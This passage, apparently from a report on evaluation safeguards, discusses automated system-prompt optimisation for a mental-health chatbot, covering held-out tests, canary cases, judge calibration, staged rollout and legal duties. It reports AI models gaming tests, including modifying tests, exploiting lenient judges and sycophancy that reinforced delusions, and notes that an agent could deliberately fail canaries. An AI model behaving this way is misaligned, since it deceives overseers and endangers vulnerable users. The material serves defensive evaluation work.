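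In his paper comparing optimisation methods, Wahi points out that a cap on the edits and examples added in each round can still allow large changes. One edit can replace a large block of text, and even a short edit can change every conversation. Changes also accumulate, so 30 rounds with two edits and one example each could add 60 edits and 30 examples. He recommends tracking the prompt's total length and cumulative change, and testing its behaviour on a separate set of messages.

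PROCTOR has stricter rules for examples, because copying a test case into the prompt is the easiest way to memorise it. Wahi requires each example to omit names and dates and state a general principle. The reviewer also looks for runs of about ten words that match a training case. Instructions are harder to check. "Ask about suicide if the user is giving away possessions" and "ask about suicide if the user is clearing out a garage" look alike, but clinicians would recognise the first as a warning sign whatever the test contained. Wahi leaves this distinction to the reviewer because a text search cannot make it.

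Developers can also prevent the optimiser from editing some of the text. The wellbeing team could store a clause such as "if a user may be at risk of suicide, ask directly and offer the crisis line" in a separate file, and have the software add it to every candidate prompt. This would stop the optimiser from deleting the clause, which is what Wahi's optimiser did to the tax rules. But the optimiser could still weaken the clause by adding an instruction to ask only when a user describes a plan.

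In one incident in Wahi's records, four cases timed out after he removed the agents' file tools, because the prompt still told the agent to read a reference file. The optimiser added an instruction further down the prompt not to use file tools when none were available, but this fixed only two of the cases. Nearly the same instruction fixed all four when it was placed at the top and explicitly given priority. An earlier instruction could override a locked safety clause at the end of a prompt in the same way, although four cases are weak evidence about where to put the clause.

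Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, provide stronger evidence that a model's behaviour can change even when a clause in its prompt is locked. They gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. They compared four prompts, all of which ordered the model, in capitals, not to modify the tests. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a looser prompt and 1% of the time under the strictest, which also told it to stop and report any flawed test. The wellbeing team would therefore have to test whether the chatbot still follows the locked clause under each new prompt.

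### Accepting or rejecting a new prompt

Let $p$ be the current prompt and $p'$ the edited one. Write $M(p') = 1$ if the edit passes every mechanical check, $T(p') = 1$ if the reviewer approves it, and $R$ for the pass rate on the training cases. PROCTOR installs and keeps the new prompt only if

$$M(p') = 1, \qquad T(p') = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad R(p') \ge R(p).$$

An edit that fails a mechanical check is rejected even if the reviewer approves it. If the pass rate falls after an edit is installed, the coordinator either restores the old prompt or asks the drafter to fix what the edit broke while keeping the improvement.

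The checks run in order of how much computation they need, starting with mechanical checks, which need almost none. In the one run for which Wahi kept full accounts, the critic, drafter and reviewer together used about 15,000 tokens (the units in which language models process text), while running the tests used about 45 million. Screening every edit before testing it therefore adds little to the total computation.

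Over about fifty rounds on ten suites, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversions.

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after installation | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit put a placeholder in place of the rubric | 1 |
| The agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

The reviewer had approved all six edits that lowered the pass rate. One lowered it from 88.9% to 33.3%, which would be a fall from eight passes to three on a suite of nine cases. Only running the tests exposed these six edits, so reading an edit is evidently a poor way to predict its effect.

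Some of the other entries are weaker evidence. PROCTOR's instructions to the drafter allowed three examples per edit, while the mechanical check allowed one. Wahi says two of the example-cap rejections came from this mismatch, so those edits may have been fine. The table also counts the placeholder prompt, which a human audit caught, and the impossible case, which was an authoring mistake. That leaves nine changes that the checks clearly stopped as designed.

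Nobody counted the bad edits that got through, so the share that the checks catch is unknown. Wahi says three of his eleven kinds of failure have no mechanical remedy. These include a judge that rates a trivial fault as worse than a serious one, and a judge that requires a particular phrase. The pass-rate rule also depends on correct labels. When the optimiser deleted the tax rules to match a wrong label, the pass rate would have risen.

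An overall pass rate can rise when a prompt edit reduces one harm but increases another. An edit to the wellbeing prompt might fix five conversations about exam stress and break four about suicide, and PROCTOR's rule would keep the edit. A safer rule requires the new prompt to pass in each safety category separately, such as each of VERA-MH's five dimensions.

Chance makes that rule difficult to apply strictly. Suppose the old and new prompts both truly pass 90% of cases in each of five categories, and the developers test each prompt on 100 cases per category. The new prompt has about a 55% chance of scoring at least as well as the old one in any one category. If the results are independent, its chance of doing so in all five is only

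$$0.55^5 \approx 0.05.$$

The developers would reject an equally safe prompt 95% of the time. If they allowed a drop of up to five points in each category, they would accept such a prompt about 60% of the time. But the chatbot could then lose one real point in every round and be ten points worse after ten rounds without failing the rule. Comparing each candidate with the deployed prompt, instead of the last one accepted, prevents small losses from building up unnoticed during a search.

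### Held-out tests

A rise in the training score may mean only that the prompt overfits the training cases. PROCTOR therefore sets some cases aside before the first round, and the critic, drafter and reviewer never see them. After each round, the coordinator records only the overall pass rate on the held-out cases. It warns if the training score improves but the held-out score does not.

On Wahi's largest suite, with 81 training cases and 19 held out, the training score rose by 11.1 points and the held-out score by 10.5. He considers this the one result in his study that supports a claim of generalisation. In whole cases, the gains are

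$$\frac{9}{81} = 11.1\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2}{19} = 10.5\%.$$

The close match means little, because the held-out score could move only in steps of 5.3 points. If the new prompt were no better than the old one and chance changed the results of two held-out cases, both would improve one time in four. The gain may be real, but two cases are too few to establish it.

His other suites provide even less evidence. PROCTOR skips the held-out test for suites with fewer than 20 cases, including seven of his ten. The smaller held-out sets had four to eight cases, so one case moved the score by 12 to 25 points.

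### How a held-out test wears out

A held-out test also becomes less reliable each time developers use its result to decide what to do next. Suppose the wellbeing team checks every new prompt on the same held-out conversations and returns to the previous prompt whenever the score drops. The optimiser never reads those conversations, but the team is selecting prompts that happen to do well on them.

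*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes the same problem in machine-learning competitions. Teams repeatedly submit a model, see its score on hidden data and adjust it. Eventually, their scores keep rising while real performance does not. Hardt warns that a company's internal benchmark can become unreliable in the same way if engineers use it for every decision.

An experiment in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how large the error can get. The training and held-out sets each contained 10,000 records, and each record had 10,000 random measurements and a random binary label, so no rule could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation in each. The analyst then predicted the label from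 the sum of 500 of these measurements, each given the sign of its correlation. This rule's measured accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%.

A short calculation shows where the 63% comes from. With 10,000 records, the correlation between a random measurement and the label has a standard deviation of 0.01. About 5% of the measurements pass the analyst's filter by luck, which is roughly 500. Because only lucky ones remain, their average correlation in the held-out set is about 0.015. Together, 500 of them favour the correct label by about $500 \times 0.01525 = 7.6$, against random variation of $\sqrt{500} = 22.4$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the apparent accuracy is

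$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{7.6}{22.4}\right) \approx 0.63.$$

The analyst looked up a held-out correlation for each of 10,000 measurements. A prompt search that uses 50 overall scores gets much less information about its held-out set, so the set should remain reliable for much longer.

The speed depends on how much each answer reveals. Suppose a held-out test has 2,000 cases. For a prompt chosen without reference to the test, a standard inequality limits the chance that the measured pass rate is off by more than five points to

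$$2e^{-2 \times 0.05^2 \times 2000} = 2e^{-10} \approx 0.00009.$$

Now suppose the developers choose the prompt after seeing ten earlier results from the same test. If each result was only "pass" or "fail", there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sequences of results, and each could have led them to a different prompt. The chance of such an error is then at most $1{,}024 \times 0.00009$, or about 9%. If each result was an exact score out of 2,000, there are about $10^{33}$ possible sequences, so the calculated limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, but they are a reason to report as little as possible. PROCTOR hides the held-out conversations from its language models but still produces an exact pass rate after every round.

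Dwork and colleagues designed a method called Thresholdout to let analysts reuse a held-out set more times. It compares the average score on the training set with the average on the held-out set. If the two averages are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out average with some random noise and uses up one unit of a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. When the researchers repeated their experiment with this method, the false accuracy disappeared.

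The formal guarantee is impractical for a wellbeing chatbot. To check 50 prompts, allow five warnings and be 95% sure that every answer is within five points of the truth, the developers would need about 25 million held-out conversations under the paper's theorem. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones.

A more practical measure is to keep two held-out sets. The developers consult one during the search and use the other only once, to test the prompt they intend to release. If they revise the prompt because of that final result, they need new cases for the next final test. Neither set will reveal the judge's own mistakes, so finding those requires a different judge.

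### Canary cases

A canary case has a reference answer that no system could produce without cheating. The name comes from security, where a canary token is a credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use exposes an intruder. Wahi adopted the idea after he learned from the faulty contract case that his agents were reading old results. He plants a canary case in a suite and stops to investigate if he sees a perfect score.

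In one test of the wellbeing chatbot, a simulated user could talk about a football match while the scoring rule requires the chatbot to ask about a brother called Daniel. The user never mentions a brother, so a chatbot that asks about Daniel must have got the name from the test materials, probably through its prompt. The developers have to leave this case out of the average score because including it would reward the optimiser for the leak.

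*ImpossibleBench* applies the same principle to collections of tasks. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to alter the tests, for example by changing an expected result from 2 to 3, and counted every pass as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks involving large codebases, but only 2.9% of the altered short programming problems. A single canary would usually expose cheating at the higher rate, but five independent canaries would expose it only 14% of the time at the lower rate.

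Hiding the tests from the models reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, although it also lowered their scores on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, but a model could still write code that recognised a particular test. Zhong and colleagues also let models stop and flag a faulty task for a person, which cut GPT-5's cheating on one set from 54% to 9%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These models date from 2025, and the rates for newer ones may be quite different.

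A canary has an advantage over asking another model to look for cheating, because it does not require interpreting the agent's conduct. Zhong and colleagues gave language models transcripts of known cheating. The models recognised 86% to 89% of the cases involving short problems, but only 42% to 65% of those involving large codebases.

A pass on a canary can still be a false alarm. The researchers discarded 8.8% of one type of altered task from the large codebases, and 3.4% of another, because the original solution or the unchanged code passed. A canary also detects only certain kinds of gaming. It would miss a chatbot that uses a caring preamble to persuade a lenient judge, because the preamble would not help the chatbot to ask about Daniel. An agent that recognised the planted case could also avoid detection by failing it deliberately.

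### Checking the judge against people

All of these safeguards except the mechanical checks rely on the judge's scores. Engineers at Dropbox calibrated their judges before they optimised the chat assistant. People reviewed a sample of the company's internal chats, scored them on qualities such as relevance and choice of sources, and wrote down why each answer succeeded or failed. The engineers then used GEPA and another optimiser to rewrite the judges' prompts and bring the judges' scores closer to the human ones. For instance, if a judge scored answers based on outdated information too highly, the engineers could correct that fault without changing the rest of the rubric.

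Jumani and Meyerzon used the improved judges to optimise the assistant's system prompt, testing each candidate on past internal chats and comparing it with the prompt in service. They report 26% fewer incomplete answers after launch and 13% fewer answers that missed a key part of the request. These results are encouraging, but they give no figures for how closely the judges matched people before or after calibration, and do not say whether people or the same judges counted the incomplete answers. If the judges did, part of the improvement could come from the assistant adapting to them.

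Calibrating a judge with an optimiser creates another loop that can overfit. Wahi tuned his code-quality judge on 15 directories and reached 80% exact agreement with human scores (12 of 15). With the same prompt, agreement on the full set of 54 was 51.9% (28 of 54). If the 15 were part of the 54, the judge matched only about 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of the drop may come from the reference scores, because a language model supplied them for those 39.

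He also reports six versions of the judge, all tested on the full set.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions against leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in backend code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 23 | 0.72 |
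| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

The changes in rounds 2 to 5 produced no clear improvement. In round 6, Wahi left the rubric alone and made the judge write its reasons before its score. A language model generates text in order, so if the judge gives its score first, the reasons that follow may only justify that score. The new order is easy to implement and has a plausible mechanism, but the gain over the original judge was three directories in a single run. This result does not show that rewriting a rubric is generally useless, especially since VERA-MH's developers improved their judge by replacing one large rubric with a series of narrow questions.

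Developers can add a second judge that plays no part in the search, and release a prompt only if both judges pass it. A prompt that has merely picked up phrases the first judge scores highly should be less likely to pass both. Suppose each judge misses 20% of severe failures. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%, but if they miss the same conversations, the second judge adds nothing. Wahi warns that different judges can all favour long answers or familiar wording, and that the benefit of using several judges inside a prompt search is still untested. The second judge also loses its independence if developers pass its feedback to the optimiser.

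As *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* demonstrates, whoever can alter the feedback can steer the prompt, so developers need to protect its source.

### Reading the prompt and removing exploits

A person can read the finished prompt and delete any line that exploits the judge. Biddulph and Carroll tested this kind of repair on prompts that GEPA had optimised against deliberately flawed rewards, using a language model to remove the exploitative instructions and keep the rest. The models then generally exploited the reward less often, did better on the intended task and scored lower on the flawed reward.

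In the setting with deluded users, the researchers first cut the parts of the prompt that did not contribute to the reward. They then kept only the instructions for replying to sceptics and applied them to all users. With this prompt, the model stopped reinforcing delusions.

PROCTOR keeps an edit only if the pass rate does not fall, so it would reject a repair that lowered the chatbot's score from a faulty judge. If the wellbeing team installed the repaired prompt by hand and restarted the optimiser, it could easily write the exploit again, so the team has to correct the judge as well as the prompt.

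Removing the obvious lines was not always enough. Besides the list of pseudoscientific words that still led the model to support delusions, Biddulph and Carroll found a leftover line in their multiple-choice setting, where some questions came with a fake grading script that pointed to a wrong answer. The line described the model as a "logic engine" designed to interact with a grading script, and it made the model copy the script's answer more often. Sample replies left in a prompt can have a similar effect, because the model may imitate them without being told to. Developers would have to rerun the tests to find out how much exploitation remained.

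Biddulph and Carroll expect that a person could find most such remnants, since each optimisation run produces only one prompt to inspect. A person is less likely to find exploits that look like good professional style, such as a caring preamble.

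## Checks before and after release

By the end of an optimisation run, the winning prompt has passed the judge many times, and it may also have passed a held-out test and a second judge. Almost all of this evidence comes from simulated users and language models that grade text. If the prompt won by exploiting a weakness that such graders share, the developers learn very little from another good grade.

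Suppose the wellbeing team thinks there is a 30% chance that its new prompt games the judge. A sound prompt and a gaming one would both pass a further automated test 95% of the time, so a pass leaves the chance at 30%. Now suppose that clinicians who read the conversations would approve a sound prompt 90% of the time and a gaming one 40% of the time. If they approve this one, the chance that it games the judge falls to

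$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.9} = 0.16.$$

The clinicians reject more sound prompts than the automated test does, but their approval is stronger evidence that a prompt is sound because they are less likely to approve a gaming prompt.

### Blind review and open-ended testing

In a blind review, the team mixes conversations from the old and new prompts, removes the scores and labels, and asks clinicians to rate them. A clinician who knew that the new prompt had scored 96% might rate its replies more generously. The sample should include some conversations chosen at random and some of those the judge scored highest, where gaming is most likely to be hidden.

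Even a small review can find common failures. In *Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy*, two licensed psychotherapists acted out 12 scripted scenarios about suicide and substance use with an avatar running on GPT-4o. Two other psychotherapists rated its replies, found problems in 29% of the conversations, and rated 12.5% as highly critical. If each tester played every scenario once, that would be 7 and 3 of 24 conversations.

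Reviewers also need room to report problems that the rating form doesn't mention. *PAIR-SAFE*, in which one model reviews another's replies and sends some back for revision, had people check the revisions in two ways. Sixty mental-health professionals rated single replies blind on seven scales, such as empathy and safety. The revised replies did better on six of the seven, and the average for safety rose from 4.03 to 4.43. A clinician on the research team then read 48 pairs of replies, before and after revision, noted what had changed, and judged 30 revisions clearly better, 8 much the same and 10 worse. Some of the worse ones had a fault that none of the seven scales covered: a supportive statement had replaced an open question, so the client had less chance to work out their own reasons for changing.

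For the wellbeing chatbot, the equivalent would be a few days in which clinicians and people who have been through a crisis talk to it as they like and report anything that bothers them. Even if they can't say exactly what is wrong, a comment like "It agrees with me too quickly" is useful because the team can turn it into a specific test.

### Someone who can refuse

Open-ended reports help only if somebody can act on them. Testers raised doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update in informal sessions that OpenAI called "vibe checks", but the safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harms by malicious users.

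In its statement of 2 May 2025, the company promised to change this process by formally approving a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination would be grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. The company also planned an optional "alpha" phase in some cases, in which interested users could try a model early and comment on it. It said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

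OpenAI's later tests for emotional reliance and delusions show that it did broaden its evaluations. Its promise to block a launch on qualitative evidence is much harder to verify. New test scores can't confirm it, and the statement neither names anyone who may refuse a launch nor commits OpenAI to publishing refusals. There is some reason to want more than a promise, since Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* compares the company's account of the update with its earlier public commitments, which included "rigorous measurement", and concludes that the release was premature.

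The wellbeing team could give the power to refuse a release to a named clinical lead whose pay and targets don't depend on the score or the launch date. To prevent one person's hunch from blocking a good prompt indefinitely, the team can require written reasons and a test of the suspicion, such as a fresh set of conversations in which simulated users ask the agent to agree with them. The suspicion would delay the release while the team runs the test, but wouldn't settle the matter by itself.

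### Releasing to a few users first

Real users will write things that neither the clinicians nor the simulated users wrote, so developers often give a new version to a small share of users first. Suppose the wellbeing service handles 100,000 conversations a week, of which 1% involve a crisis, and the chatbot fails in 2% of crises under the old prompt. If the developers give the new prompt 5% of the traffic, it will be used in 5,000 conversations a week, including about 50 crises. On average, the chatbot will fail in one of those crises if the failure rate is still 2%, and in three if the new prompt triples the rate to 6%.

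The developers have to decide in advance how many failures will end the trial. The table gives the chance that each rule stops the trial.

| Conversations in the trial | Crises | Stop at | Chance of stopping if the prompt is no worse | Chance of stopping if failures triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 failure | 18% | 46% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 3 failures | 8% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 8 failures | 5% | 92% |

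A one-week trial would miss a tripling of the most serious failures about four times in ten. The four-week trial is much more reliable, but it stops only after eight people in crisis have had a bad response. A small trial therefore limits how many people a bad prompt reaches, but it is poor evidence that a prompt is safe.

Fixing the number beforehand stops a team eager to launch from explaining away the third failure. It also keeps the error rates in the table valid. A count of failures can only go up, so the developers can check it every day without causing extra false alarms. If they instead compared the two prompts' average scores every day, each comparison would be another opportunity for a difference to appear by chance.

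The trial also has to measure the right outcomes. OpenAI judged its A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and later admitted that these did not show sycophancy in enough detail. Adding more users would not have solved that problem. A trial of a few weeks also would not show whether people come to depend on the chatbot over a year.

If the trial fails, the developers need a version to go back to. A prompt is quicker to restore than a model, but restoring it may not bring back the old behaviour if the supplier has since updated the underlying model. They should store each approved prompt with the exact model version and settings it was tested on, and practise switching back before they need to.

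### Checks on live conversations

After release, separate software can monitor each conversation for danger. Stamatis and colleagues describe a two-stage crisis detector in Ash, the mental-health chatbot discussed earlier. A fast model, tuned to miss as little as possible, flags user messages that might indicate suicide or self-harm. A slower language model then removes false alarms before the app shows its banner of crisis resources.

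The detector has no access to the chatbot's replies or internal state, so a prompt that makes the chatbot sound caring can't mislead it, though it might mislead a judge. The prompt can still affect what users write. If the chatbot changes the subject whenever a user sounds hopeless, fewer users will write the message that would have triggered the banner. The detector also cannot catch a harmful reply, such as one that confirms a delusion, if the user has shown no sign of suicide risk.

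*PAIR-SAFE* checks each reply before it goes out. A judge model reads the reply with the last four turns and scores it against a rubric for motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the counsellor helps people find their own reasons to change. On every dimension, the reply has to meet a threshold halfway between the average scores of good and poor human counselling sessions. If it falls short, the judge sends it back once with comments. The researchers ran 259 simulated conversations in each of three conditions: with this judge, with a generic judge and with no judge.

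The generic judge, which was instructed to look for safety, helpfulness and empathy, sent back 0.39% of replies, while the judge with the counselling rubric sent back 32.67%. Conversations with the generic judge scored about the same as those with no judge, so adding a second model achieves little unless it has specific criteria.

The rubric improved the scores, but the judge that gave those scores also generated the revision requests. The scores therefore partly measure how well a model can meet the judge's criteria when told what they are. When the researchers allowed more rounds of revision, the share of conversations that met a quality threshold rose from 77% after one round to 88% after four. They read the later revisions and found mostly more generic phrasing, with little real improvement. This is a small example of Goodhart's law inside the safeguard. The blind ratings from professionals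 are better evidence that the first round of revision helps.

A rubric that suits ordinary counselling may be wrong for a crisis. Motivational interviewing discourages excessive questioning, and with GPT-6 Sol writing the replies, questions per turn fell by half. But in a crisis, the chatbot has to ask directly about suicide. PAIR-SAFE does not test this conflict, and it states that the system is not designed for crises or self-harm.

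ASTRA is separate from the chatbot and uses GPT-5 to check whole conversations for eight kinds of problem, four on the user's side and four on the chatbot's. In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) tested it on 100 invented conversations, each 15 to 60 turns long. Three licensed clinicians wrote the conversations and were told to make half of the risks subtle. The researchers compared ASTRA's answers with those of two human raters, and a third rater settled disagreements.

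ASTRA found every conversation in which the user showed signs of self-harm, with no false alarms. It was worse at detecting bad responses by the chatbot to those signs, catching 74% of them, or about 17 of 23. This second figure matters more to the wellbeing team, which monitors a new prompt to detect bad responses. If the one-week trial above relied on a monitor that caught 74% of failures, the chance of stopping a prompt that tripled the number of failures would fall from 58% to 38%.

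The perfect record on users' self-harm is also less certain than it looks. The set had about 80 conversations without self-harm, and a monitor with a false-alarm rate of almost 4% could raise no false alarms in a set that small. In a service where 1% of conversations involve a crisis, about four in five of that monitor's flags would be false. Szoke and colleagues say that their results don't show ASTRA is ready for real-world use.

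Their study also gives a good reason to keep people involved. The human raters worked from the same written definitions as ASTRA, so close agreement shows that the model applies those definitions much as people do, but not that the definitions are complete. After the first 50 conversations, one of the raters noticed that the definitions didn't cover a chatbot's poor response to signs that a child was being abused or neglected, and the researchers added it.

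### Why the run-time check needs a different judge

The easiest run-time check to add would be the judge that the developers already have. Szoke and colleagues cite the view that a system cannot be its own safety monitor, and a reused judge has a similar weakness even though it is a separate model. Suppose the judge detects 80% of severe failures. Before optimisation, the chatbot fails severely in 100 of 10,000 conversations, so the judge would catch 80 and miss 20. The optimiser then removes 70 of the 80 failures that the judge detects and none of the others, which reduces the total from 100 to 30.

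| | Failures the judge recognises | Failures it misses | Share caught at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| After optimisation | 10 | 20 | 33% |

The judge is as good as before, but the optimiser has removed most of the failures the judge can detect. A different check that recognised 80% of failures of any kind would catch 24 of the remaining 30. A second language model will probably miss some of the same conversations as the judge, so it would catch between 10 and 24. A check with a different kind of input, such as a detector that reads only the user's messages or a nurse who reads a random sample, is more likely to be independent of the judge.

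### Keeping live results away from the optimiser

Developers will want to give the optimiser data from live checks, because real conversations provide better data than simulated ones. Suppose an external monitor flags 40 of the wellbeing chatbot's conversations each week, and the developers add this count to the cost function. The next prompt may reduce the count to 15 because the chatbot handles crises better, or because it steers people away from dark subjects, so they write less that the monitor would flag. The fall would have been good evidence of improvement if the count had stayed out of the cost function, but now the developers need another measure to find out why it fell.

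Similarly, OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly to earn good ratings from users and then used users' ratings to check it in A/B tests, so the model's good results were unsurprising.

The team should still learn from real failures, so it needs a rule about what may pass from the audit to the optimiser. Clinicians can read the flagged conversations and turn confirmed failures into new test cases, with users' consent and without identifying details. The team should use the overall flag rate, and a fresh random sample of conversations that clinicians read each month, only to decide whether to keep or withdraw a prompt. A good response to a conversation is no longer independent evidence once that conversation has become a test case.

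This separation slows the problem but does not remove it. When the team changes the prompt in response to an audit and keeps the change only if the next audit's results improve, it is optimising against the audit, though more slowly than the optimiser would. The audit becomes less reliable with repeated use, much as a held-out test does, so its questions and readers need to change from time to time.

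### Legal duties when a chatbot changes

California has the most specific rules for chatbots of this kind. Its first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which would probably include the wellbeing chatbot. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It requires operators to maintain a protocol that prevents the chatbot from producing suicidal content and refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). From July 2027, operators must also report the number of these referrals each year.

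SB 243 imposes no duty specific to updates. An operator may replace the system prompt every night, as long as the crisis protocol stays in place. The annual count of referrals would also be little help in judging a change, since it could rise if the chatbot got better at noticing risk or if it started sending everyone to a hotline.

A second law, SB 1119, does cover changes. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 with OpenAI's public support, according to the L.A. Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that admits children must carry out and document a risk assessment before releasing a new or "substantially modified" chatbot, and take reasonable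 measures against the risks it finds. These duties begin on 1 July 2027.

The law defines a substantial modification as an update to a chatbot that "materially changes its functionality or performance". This applies whether the update alters the model's weights or three lines of its prompt. An operator using an automatic optimiser would have to decide whether each new prompt was a material change, which would be very hard without measuring the chatbot's behaviour.

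If an operator evaluated the chatbot only with publicly available benchmarks, it must justify in the assessment why it ran no other tests. A team that optimised its prompt against VERA-MH and then reported only a VERA-MH score would have to defend that choice in writing. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from using excessive praise or flattery with children and from encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. Many safety scores do not cover these behaviours.

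The law also requires independent audits, but existing operators have until January 2029 to complete the first, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. They then need one every two years, and another before any substantial modification that increases the risk to children. The operator's own risk assessment determines whether the risk has increased, so a flawed assessment could also prevent the audit that would have exposed it.

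The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates chatbots that count as medical devices. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Changes within the plan then need no new application. Such a plan could suit prompt updates, but if its test were the optimiser's own score, the FDA would be approving in advance any prompt that raised the score without making the chatbot safer. Many wellbeing chatbots do not claim to diagnose or treat anyone and may fall outside these rules. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* reports that the FDA, through an advisory committee, is considering how to oversee generative tools for mental health.

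### The cost of delay

These checks take time, and people may come to harm while a good fix is delayed. In the service above, with 1,000 crises a week, a prompt that cut the failure rate from 2% to 1% would save 10 people a week from a bad response. During a four-week trial on 5% of the traffic, about 38 people would get a bad response that the new prompt would have prevented.

A bad prompt does more damage, though. One that tripled the failure rate would add 40 bad responses a week if the developers released it to everyone. Let $q$ be the chance that a new prompt is of the bad kind and $1 - q$ the chance that it is of the good kind. Immediate release does more good than harm only if

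$$40q < 10(1 - q), \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < 0.2.$$

A team would need good evidence to be confident that the risk was below one in five if an optimiser had selected the prompt from 50 candidates using an imperfect score. It would need hardly any evidence to be equally confident about a corrected phone number in the crisis message. The developers can therefore approve some changes faster than others, as long as they sort them by their effect on the chatbot's behaviour rather than their length.

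Emergencies need a separate procedure. If the chatbot starts giving dangerous replies, the team should be able to restore the last approved prompt at once, because that prompt has already passed the checks. An emergency edit, like the one OpenAI made to GPT-4o's system prompt, is riskier because every user gets the new prompt before it has been through the usual review. The wellbeing team could allow such an edit if the clinical lead approves it and it has an expiry date. The old prompt would return on that date unless the new one had passed the usual review.
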